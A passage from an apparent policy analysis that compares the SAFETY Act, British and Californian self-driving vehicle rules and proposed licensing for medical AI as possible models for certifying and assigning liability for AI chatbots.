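The SAFETY Act extends this defense to companies that never worked from government specifications, including those that sell only to private customers. DHS reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's own specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses.

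Whether a product performs as intended is partly a question about its behavior, but the answer depends on what the seller intended. For example, DHS's approval of one company's dog teams covers finding stationary explosives in vehicles, cargo, luggage and boxes, but excludes following a scent to a moving target. An AI developer could likewise ask an examiner to certify only a chatbot's answers about drug combinations. Those answers would be easier to test than the whole chatbot, but the legal protection should then cover only them.

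The statute gives a certified seller a rebuttable presumption that the contractor defense applies. This is much stronger than a presumption of reasonable care, because a plaintiff can overcome it only by proving fraud or willful misconduct by the seller in what it told DHS. The regulations also require clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately tried to deceive DHS. In the bomb example, a certified maker would owe nothing for a bad design or a missing warning, even if its engineers knew that the machine missed certain explosives, as long as the company had not hidden this from DHS. The presumption would apparently still hold if they discovered the flaw after the review.

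Under the SAFETY Act, a plaintiff can defeat the presumption that the government contractor defense applies only by showing that the seller lied to DHS. The evidence of a lie would be in the seller's application, which DHS keeps confidential. *Buckman*, by contrast, bars patients from suing over lies to the FDA.

### Product changes and loss of protection

A designation lasts five to eight years, and a certification lasts as long as the designation it accompanies. The seller can apply for renewal during the last two years of the term. Expiry affects only later sales, so a detector sold in the final week stays covered for as long as someone uses it.

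DHS was stricter about changes at first. Under its 2003 interim rule, protection ended automatically if a seller made a change without approval that could significantly reduce safety or effectiveness. Companies and the American Bar Association's public contract lawyers objected that a plaintiff could search a product's history after an attack and argue that some small change had ended the protection years earlier. DHS largely accepted this objection.

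Under the 2006 rule, a seller can change its product without telling DHS if the product still fits the description in the award. If it no longer fits, the seller must notify DHS promptly. DHS then has 60 days to approve the change, ask for more information or order the seller to make the product fit the description again. If DHS does nothing, the change counts as approved. If the seller disobeys an order, DHS can announce that the award does not cover the changed product. Protection never ends automatically or retroactively, and a customer's own changes do not affect it unless the seller agreed to them.

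This certainty is valuable to sellers, but a written description is a poor way to identify software whose behavior can change while the description stays true. The approval for RaySecur's mail scanner covers software updates. Even if an update made it miss more threats, the scanner could still match its description as a "millimeter wave-based detector designed to screen mail content for threats." DHS could help by writing performance criteria into an award, but the regulations require them only where practicable. Under an FDA change control plan, a company could not release a new version that missed its target score.

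### Approvals and processing times

DHS approved six technologies in the program's first 16 months, which ended in February 2005. It then improved the process and approved 68 more in the next 14 months. The total passed 1,000 around the program's fifteenth year, according to HSToday. DHS issued 75 approvals in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, a repost of the directorate's review of that year.

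The regulations allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. DHS can add 45 days without giving a reason, for a total of 165, and a request for more information can make the process longer. The department's *SAFETY Act Metrics* tracks how many applications have been under evaluation for more than 165 days. A rejected applicant has no right of appeal.

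The Department of Homeland Security's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act*, a 2024 paperwork filing, estimates that the agency will receive 130 designation and 10 certification applications a year. A designation application takes a company about 80 hours. The department also expects only 20 notices of product changes a year. At 75 approvals a year and a minimum term of five years, several hundred awards would be in force at once, so most sellers probably go years without reporting a change. They may be changing their products very little, or their product descriptions may be broad enough to cover the changes.

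The Department of Homeland Security warns in its *Special Announcements* that a growing number of applications lack the information needed to judge whether the technology is effective.

### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at a music festival. He killed 58 people and injured hundreds. Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), whose services DHS had certified, provided security at the festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the festival grounds, did not appear in DHS's database of approvals.

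In July 2018, MGM sued more than a thousand victims who had sued it or threatened to, asking only for a ruling that it owed them nothing. Its complaint (MGM Resorts, 2018) relied on DHS's regulations, under which victims can sue the seller of an approved technology but not its customers or "downstream users." MGM argued that any lawsuit over the shooting would raise questions about evacuation and exits at the concert, and could therefore cost CSC money. It concluded that the Act governed the whole dispute and that the victims could sue only CSC. This would have extended the protection of the concert guards' certificate to the hotel, where, according to the victims' lawyer Robert Eglet, MGM's own staff had ignored warning signs about a guest with bags full of guns.

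Robert Rabin, who teaches tort law at Stanford, compared MGM to a beer vendor at a stadium with approved guards. If the vendor sells a fan 20 beers and the fan then injures someone while driving drunk, he argued, the guards' approval should not protect the vendor. Brian Finch, a lawyer in Washington, told the ABA Journal that MGM was "drawing far too broad of a circle" (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*). These objections are convincing about what Congress intended, but MGM was quoting the regulations almost word for word. DHS had written them broadly on purpose, to stop plaintiffs from getting around the cap by suing a seller's customers.

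The protections also apply only to an "act of terrorism," which the statute defines as an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines was unlawful, caused harm in the United States and involved weapons or methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The statute does not require a political motive. MGM argued that the shooting plainly qualified and that a judge could say so. DHS answered that the decision belonged to the Secretary, who had not made one. A seller can therefore hold a certificate for years and learn only after an attack whether its protections apply.

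On October 3, 2018, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, in *In re Route 91 Harvest Festival Shootings* (2018), refused MGM's request to combine the cases in one federal court. Claims Journal's *Panel Rejects MGM’s Request to Consolidate Vegas Mass Shooting Suits* (2018) reported that victims had filed only 38 negligence suits by then and had withdrawn 34 of them. The panel generally does not count possible future suits. Two years later, a Nevada state judge approved an $800 million settlement with more than 4,000 victims and relatives, according to Panish Shea Ravipudi's *Sheppard v. Mandalay Bay LLC*.

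Finch had called the case the first test of the Act in 15 years. The settlement left open whether the Act covered the shooting or protected MGM. A company sure of its immunity is unlikely to have agreed to pay so much, although MGM also had its reputation to consider.

### What the record shows about safety

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security said it could not determine whether technologies covered by the SAFETY Act would help prevent attacks. It also said the Act might increase the number of products but lower their average effectiveness, because companies that fear lawsuits develop only the products with the highest demand. It tentatively concluded that the public would still benefit overall.

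Attacks are so rare that even 20 more years of experience might not show whether the approved security works. Suppose 500 approved venues each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious attack in any year, or about one attack every 20 years among them. If the approved security did nothing, the chance of 20 years without an attack would be about 37%. If it halved the risk, the chance would be about 61%, so 20 years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the security worked.

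Outsiders cannot easily check the reviews either. DHS treats even the existence of an application as confidential, so they cannot calculate its rejection rate or compare rejected products with approved ones. The public numbers mainly show that companies want the protection. For example, DHS expects about 60 companies to apply for renewal each year.

### Copying the Act for AI

The Act already protects some AI products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* reports that DHS has designated Evolv's AI-powered bag scanner. The protection covers only acts of terrorism, so if the scanner missed a knife that a student then used in a fight, ordinary injury law would presumably apply to Evolv.

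A similar law for chatbots could cover catastrophes, as some AI bills do, or everyday harm such as bad medical advice. The Act's original justification would apply to a law about catastrophes, since private insurers may not cover the largest losses. But as with the Act, there would be a lack of evidence about whether certification works, because a model could go years without facing the event it was certified for. A law about everyday harm would produce evidence quickly, since a popular chatbot answers huge numbers of questions and examiners could compare its error rates before and after certification. However, the case for capping liability would be weaker, because insurers are used to pricing frequent, modest losses.

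In either version, the insurance requirement seems more worth copying than the contractor defense. Insurance gives victims someone to collect from, and an insurer has its own reasons to monitor the model's behavior after each update. The contractor defense would protect a developer that was honest with its examiner during the review, regardless of what it learned about the model afterward.

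## Self-driving vehicles: authorization in Britain and permits in California

When a government allows a car to drive itself on public roads, it is approving the behavior of an AI system. Officials may also check the company's procedures, but they mainly judge whether the car drives well enough. In California, a company that satisfies the regulators gets permission to operate but no protection from lawsuits. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a legal protection for the person in the driver's seat rather than the company.

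### The self-driving test

Under the British Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorize a vehicle that passes the "self-driving test." To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is watching the road to step in immediately, so a car that steers itself while the driver supervises does not qualify. A vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic offense is acceptably low.

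The authorization must name the feature that passed and the places and conditions it passed for. A car could qualify for highways in dry weather but not for city streets.

A separate statement of safety principles determines what counts as safe. The Act requires ministers to write it with the aim that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads will be safer with them than without them. This standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement, sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. In an earlier consultation, 39% of respondents opposed that level, some because they wanted a stricter one. The department replies that nobody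 has defined a stricter standard that an examiner could measure, and that a draft international regulation also uses the careful and competent standard.

The draft does not define careful and competent driving very precisely either. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around pedestrians and cyclists. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, and crash figures become available only after the cars are on the road. Examiners can check behavior before then, in simulation, on a track or in traffic. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that British driving examiners use for this purpose.

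The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers in these tests will also be as safe as careful drivers, which is plausible for ordinary traffic. But a driving test for people is short because the examiner can take for granted many things that nobody can take for granted with software, such as that the driver would notice a person trapped under the car.

### Immunity for the user

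The Act defines the user-in-charge as a person who sits in position to take control while an authorized feature is driving. Under Part 2, this person commits no offense arising from the way the car is driven. If the car runs a red light or kills a pedestrian, for example, prosecutors cannot charge the user-in-charge with dangerous driving.

Some cars will be able to tell the user to take over, and the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, bad parking by someone who then walks away from the car, or a user who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorized conditions. The user still counts as the driver for other purposes, so the immunity does not excuse being drunk or unlicensed. In court it works much like an affirmative defense, since whoever relies on it must prove that the person was a user-in-charge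 at the time.

If the government suspends a car's authorization and the user could not reasonably have known about the suspension, the user keeps the immunity. The Act thus puts the risk of a change in the car's legal status on the people who can monitor that status.

Medtronic in *Riegel* and certified sellers under the SAFETY Act gained protection from claims over their own products. British law instead gives immunity to the user, who did not design the car or take part in its test, so the company still has the same reasons to be careful. A comparable law for chatbots might protect a nurse who followed a certified system's advice within its approved use, while the developer stayed liable for the advice.

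### Who is responsible, and who pays

Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, which will normally be a company. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

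A car cannot have a guilty mind, so the test under the Act is whether its conduct would have been an offense if a person had been in control. If so, the government can order the company to prevent similar offenses, compensate the people affected or pay a penalty. Ministers may base the maximum penalty on the company's turnover.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs most injury claims. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, for example, the cyclist has to prove that the car caused the crash while driving itself, but not that anyone wrote bad software or tested it carelessly. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the insurer pays proportionately less.

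This arrangement is good for victims, and it gives insurers a reason to charge more for cars that crash often. The 2018 law covered only vehicles on a government list, and as of June 2026 the list was still empty, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). The 2024 Act replaces the list with authorization.

### Supervision after authorization

The Act allows ministers to require companies to collect data and share it with the government and with insurers. Officials can demand documents and interviews, and can search premises with a warrant. The government must have arrangements for identifying incidents, finding their causes and deciding whether to act. It must also publish a yearly report on how authorized vehicles perform.

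The Secretary of State may suspend, change or withdraw an authorization if the company has breached a requirement, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test or has committed even one traffic offense. The Secretary of State may also suspend it on suspicion alone while officials investigate. A seller under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, can keep its protection even if its product gets worse.

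Under the strictest provisions, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information when required. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. To avoid conviction, the company has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which can apply to the person the company named as responsible for the information or to a senior manager who went along with the offense. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

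### What is in force

Almost none of this applies yet. The consultation on the safety principles closed on September 9, 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before ministers can authorize any vehicle. A minister said in a parliamentary answer on June 29 that full implementation would come in the second half of 2027 (UK Parliament, 2026).

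Companies can already apply for permits to run automated passenger services. The part of the Act that covers these permits took effect on May 15, 2026, without its civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). The permits allow driverless pilot services, but a taxi service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

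Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3 without using this route. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that they licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. By that date, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit.

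### Cruise in San Francisco

California has had driverless cars for much longer than Britain. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy them, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

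On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in the city, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour and stopped on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

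Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said they showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show the full video in several meetings with officials but that bad internet connections had probably interfered. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it aloud and relied on the video to show it. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, also omitted the dragging.

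The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe for use on public roads and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to the federal safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to submitting a false report. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing permission to operate did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Because the permit gave Cruise no immunity, the woman could also claim damages. The press reported that she settled for between $8 million and $12 million.

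A few days before the crash, Cruise had published a study in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. Even if that figure was accurate, it did not measure what the car would do with a person underneath it. Cruise also held the best record of what had happened, which shows how much a regulator that judges behavior depends on the company's honesty.

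Under Britain's rules on safety information, an omission like the one in Cruise's written report could be a crime even if nobody intended to mislead, unless the company proved that it had been diligent. The 14-year offense would probably not apply, however, because the woman was already injured when the company spoke to officials. It could apply if a second person were dragged because regulators had not heard about the first.

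### California's new rules

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state adopted on April 28, 2026. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000 miles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

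Companies in California must now report system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles, as well as collisions. They must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A stalled robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can do serious harm without appearing in crash statistics. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

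The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, or the weather in which it operates. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the agency asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The agency can now impose such a limit. This seems to be an improvement, since regulators may hesitate to suspend a whole service over a problem that occurs only in fog.

The mileage requirement is a weak test on its own because it can miss a system that crashes much more often than human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times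 as often as human drivers. At that rate it would crash about 150 times in the required 50,000 miles, so the requirement would expose it. But a system that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have about a 22% chance of finishing those miles without a crash, compared with 86% for a system as safe as human drivers.

### What the crash rates show

Most of the evidence about safer systems concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two comparisons with human drivers by Kusano and colleagues, a team led by Waymo researchers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a separate study based on insurance claims. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) covers an independent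 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Waymo also publishes its own running totals.

| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury |
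| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids | 86% fewer property damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
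| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271 million | Average human driver in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious-injury crashes |

These studies use different records, yet each finds that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The comparison with newer cars makes it unlikely that this difference is due only to the age of the other vehicles. The figures for serious injuries rest on few events, however. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. That count could easily have been 1 or 8 by chance, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the human benchmark is right.

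Nearly all of these comparisons use the average driver, whereas Britain requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. A sober, attentive driver crashes less often than the average, so Waymo's advantage over such a driver must be smaller, but these figures do not show how much smaller. The draft British principles call for comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

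A good record in one city also may not carry over to another. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, although the company had only recently started driverless operations there, so the sample was probably small. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. Its doubt seems reasonable until there is data from London.

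### Why driving is easier to certify than conversation

Driving is a narrow task. The car must reach its destination without hitting anything or breaking the law. Society has spent a century measuring how well people drive, using driving tests, police reports, insurance claims and crash rates per mile. A crash usually leaves damage that somebody will report.

A chatbot has no comparable measure. People may never trace an injury to its advice, and no police officer files a report. The number of questions answered could replace miles driven, but it is unclear whose answers should be the human baseline, since the user might otherwise have asked a doctor, a friend or a search engine. A certificate limited to one task, such as answering questions about drug combinations, would come closer to a comparable measure, much as a British authorization covers a named feature in named conditions.

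Even for cars, counting events is a good way to measure safety only when the events are frequent. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo has driven slightly more than that, but over several years and with many versions of its software. If an update changes how the car brakes, nobody knows exactly how much of the old record still applies. A developer that updates a chatbot every week has the same problem, and it also has no crash count to show when something has gone wrong.

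## Licensing medical AI the way physicians are licensed

Medical licensing takes much longer than a driving test, but it still assumes that a person who has passed the exams and worked under supervision will cope with patients the examiners never thought of. Since 2025, several groups of physicians and policy advocates have proposed licensing AI in much the same way, largely because the FDA's device rules suit narrow tools better than chatbots.

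### How a physician gets and keeps a license

Each US state licenses physicians through a medical board. According to *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, an applicant needs a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college, and must pass a national exam. For most applicants this is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. Students usually take the first two in medical school and the last during residency, a period of supervised work with patients. Every state requires at least one year of residency for a full license, and some require two or three. Boards also look at applicants' health, criminal records and malpractice history, and many limit how many times applicants can take the exam.

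A physician's license covers all of medicine rather than one specialty, so a dermatologist could legally remove an appendix. In practice, hospitals prevent this by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a narrower scope of practice, the set of tasks a license permits, and in many states they need an agreement with a physician.

Physicians renew their licenses every year or two. Nearly all states require continuing education, but nobody has to retake the USMLE. Between renewals, boards depend heavily on complaints. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 new cases that year, of which 2,080 mainly alleged substandard care. A board can fine a physician or suspend or revoke the license, and FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* adds that boards can order retraining. The Kansas State Board of Healing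 Arts lists cheating on the licensing exam among its grounds for discipline.

### What the license confers

A medical license is mostly permission to sell medical services. It lets its holder treat patients, use the title of physician and prescribe drugs, although opioids and other controlled substances require a separate federal registration. Insurers generally pay only licensed providers. The license does not protect a physician from malpractice suits, though some states cap damages for pain and suffering through separate laws.

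Patients also get some protection for what they tell a physician. Federal and state privacy laws restrict what the physician can disclose, and most states recognize a privilege that lets patients keep many of these conversations out of court. Federal courts recognize a privilege for psychotherapy but generally not for other medical care.

A person who tells a chatbot about the same symptoms usually has no such privilege. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for conversations with AI to be protected like conversations with a doctor, lawyer or therapist. The first court rulings on related claims came in February 2026, and both concerned legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use documents that an executive accused of fraud had created with Anthropic's Claude and then sent to his lawyers. The judge reasoned that Claude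 is not a lawyer and that the executive had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan let a woman who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT material from the company she was suing. The judge applied an existing rule that protects preparation for a lawsuit, and treated ChatGPT as a tool. Neither court created a general privilege for AI conversations.

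A legislature could offer such a privilege to the users of certified services. It would mainly disadvantage prosecutors and other outsiders who want the conversations as evidence. Injured patients would lose little, since a patient who sues over treatment normally gives up the privilege for the records at issue. The privilege is therefore a more attractive reward for certification than immunity, though probably less valuable to developers.

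### Whether licensing improves care

Economists have long suspected that licensing protects the incomes of people who already hold licenses. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed 12 studies of service quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000), compared the teeth of Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. Recruits from strict states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care there cost more. Kleiner and colleagues later found that state rules restricting what nurse practitioners may do without a physician raised the price of a child's checkup by 3% to 16%, with no sign of an effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

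The best evidence on the other side comes from the licensing of midwives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7%. Many midwives at that time had no formal training, whereas the dentists in the lenient states had all been to dental school. One plausible reading is that a basic competence requirement helps when some practitioners are dangerous, and that further restrictions mostly raise prices.

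Medical chatbots are in some ways closer to the early midwives, since millions of people use them and no examiner has tested most of them. Each additional licensing requirement reduces the number of physicians, but restricting entry would affect the supply of AI care differently because a single approved service can treat any number of patients. The danger is that only a few large companies could afford the approval process and would then face little competition.

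### Three proposals

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing generative AI much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A developer would first get a license for its base model, as *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains. The license would list the approved tasks, the patients they cover and how independently the model may work. Hospitals could then allow less than the license permits, as they do with physicians.

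Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA in April 2026. It mainly concerns systems that work without a clinician. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its physicians, where an AI might take histories and recommend next steps but would need a clinician to prescribe. He argued that AI tools for doctors can expand care only as far as the number of doctors allows.

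The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. It would license companies that operate AI services as a new type of health care provider. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group that writes model bills, posted a draft with nearly the same text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes official policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would license the same type of provider.

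| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who licenses | Ideally a new federal board, with state boards handling discipline | A new federal office, whose certificates bind the states | A state official, with advice from a nine-member board |
| Entry test | An "AI national board examination" for each approved skill | The human median or better on all three USMLE steps, plus any relevant specialty exams | Benchmarks at or above the level of a prudent human in the specialty |
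| Supervised period | A pilot in accredited health systems | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | A provisional license, normally for two years |
| Who answers for harm | The clinician and hospital for supervised or high-risk work, the developer for more independent work | The institution that uses the AI carries "real responsibility" | The licensed company, which must have malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000 |
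| How the license ends | Suspension or revocation after complaints or poor results, with a retest every year | Expiry after one or two years unless renewed, with monitoring in between | Suspension for drift, revocation for substandard care or breaking the rules |

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have suggested a similar system, as Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*.

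### Who pays when the AI is wrong

The plan from Bressman and colleagues makes the developer liable once its model works with some independence on lower-risk tasks. Clear responsibility would help insurers price the risk, according to Dattani. But a supervising clinician who sees hundreds of fluent, mostly correct recommendations may well approve a bad one. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 paper on misdiagnosis, argues that current law already makes clinicians liable for AI errors they have limited ability to detect. The plan would also give developers a financial reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge, so that somebody else pays for errors. Splitting liability for supervised work would reduce this problem.

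Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) raised similar doubts in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal. They called the idea a "clever thought experiment" but considered liability for the AI's decisions unresolved. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that people will confront questions about liability and payment only once they accept that AI will practice some medicine.

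The federal certificate that Bergman and his coauthors want would bind the states, and Congress would have to decide whether it also blocks malpractice suits under state law. In *Riegel*, a single clause in the device law was enough to block suits under state law.

The Cicero Institute's bill is the only one of the three that specifies a cap on damages. While a company holds a provisional license, each state would cap what patients can recover from it for pain and suffering. Patients could still recover all their medical bills and lost wages, and the cap would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct.

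A company must be in "substantial compliance" with the law to keep the cap, so the protection depends more on following rules than on good test results. The cap applies while the state knows least about the AI and ends when the company earns a full license. Under the FDA system, by contrast, devices that have passed the fullest review get the most protection. The Cicero Institute defends the cap on the grounds that new companies need encouragement to enter the market. This is a fair argument for a modest cap, but patients in the trial period would bear some of the cost. Fully autonomous services would have to tell them so in advance.

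### How strict the Cicero bill would be

Many medical chatbots would not need a license, because the bill exempts AI that only gives advice about preventive care or chronic and non-critical conditions. The woman in the invented case, who asked whether she could take a painkiller with her blood thinner, would probably have been using an exempt service. Nobody would have tested its answers, though she could still sue as usual.

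For services that do need a license, the state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional license for up to 90 days once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. An AI could therefore start treating patients before any official had judged whether it was competent. A change to a SAFETY Act product can also be approved by default if DHS doesn't respond, but DHS has already examined the original product.

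The bill also tries to stop physicians from using the rules to keep out competitors. Any new rule or benchmark that materially restricts these services needs a two-thirds vote of the advisory board, or six of its nine members. The governor appoints four health care providers, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI and health technology. Any four members can block a restriction, so the four experts could block a safety benchmark that everyone else supported. The evidence on dentists and nurse practitioners gives legislators a reason to distrust professional boards, but making restrictions harder to pass than permissions seems likely to produce a weak test. The January version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, had an independent board of 11 members, while the August version gives most decisions to a single state official.

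The bill handles changes after approval better. Companies must report each year on whether the AI still meets its benchmarks, and must keep a copy of every version for two years so that officials can replay a patient's case. The copies don't have to include parts that the company cannot access, such as another developer's language model. But in many services that model produces the answers, so an update to it could change them.

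### The Healthy Technology Act

Federal law allows prescription drugs to be dispensed only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe them. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system qualify as such a practitioner if a state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar bill failed in the previous Congress, and the House referred it to committee. It will expire if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

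The Cicero Institute's bill would let some licensed services prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. One of its license classes is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance, and a company with that license would meet the Healthy Technology Act's state requirement but not its FDA requirement. Utah has started a trial without either law, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions.

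Bergman told Penn LDI that states should leave clinical competence to a federal standard and concentrate on matters such as scope of practice, supervision and insurance coverage. This would spare developers fifty different state exams, but it requires Congress to act.

### What an exam score predicts

A physician's exam score is evidence of skills that the exam did not test. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*. For each additional 20 points a doctor had scored on Step 2 of the USMLE, patients' risk of death was about 4% lower. The score is informative because human abilities are correlated, so people who learn and reason well about medicine on paper tend to do so on the ward. Anyone who reaches the exam can also do many things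 it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused.

These abilities may not go together in a language model. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in exam-style questions with "none of the other answers." The medical problems stayed the same, but the six models' accuracy fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. Some of this may reflect the awkward answer format, and newer models may do better. Still, a licensing board would worry about a physician whose score fell that far after such a small change.

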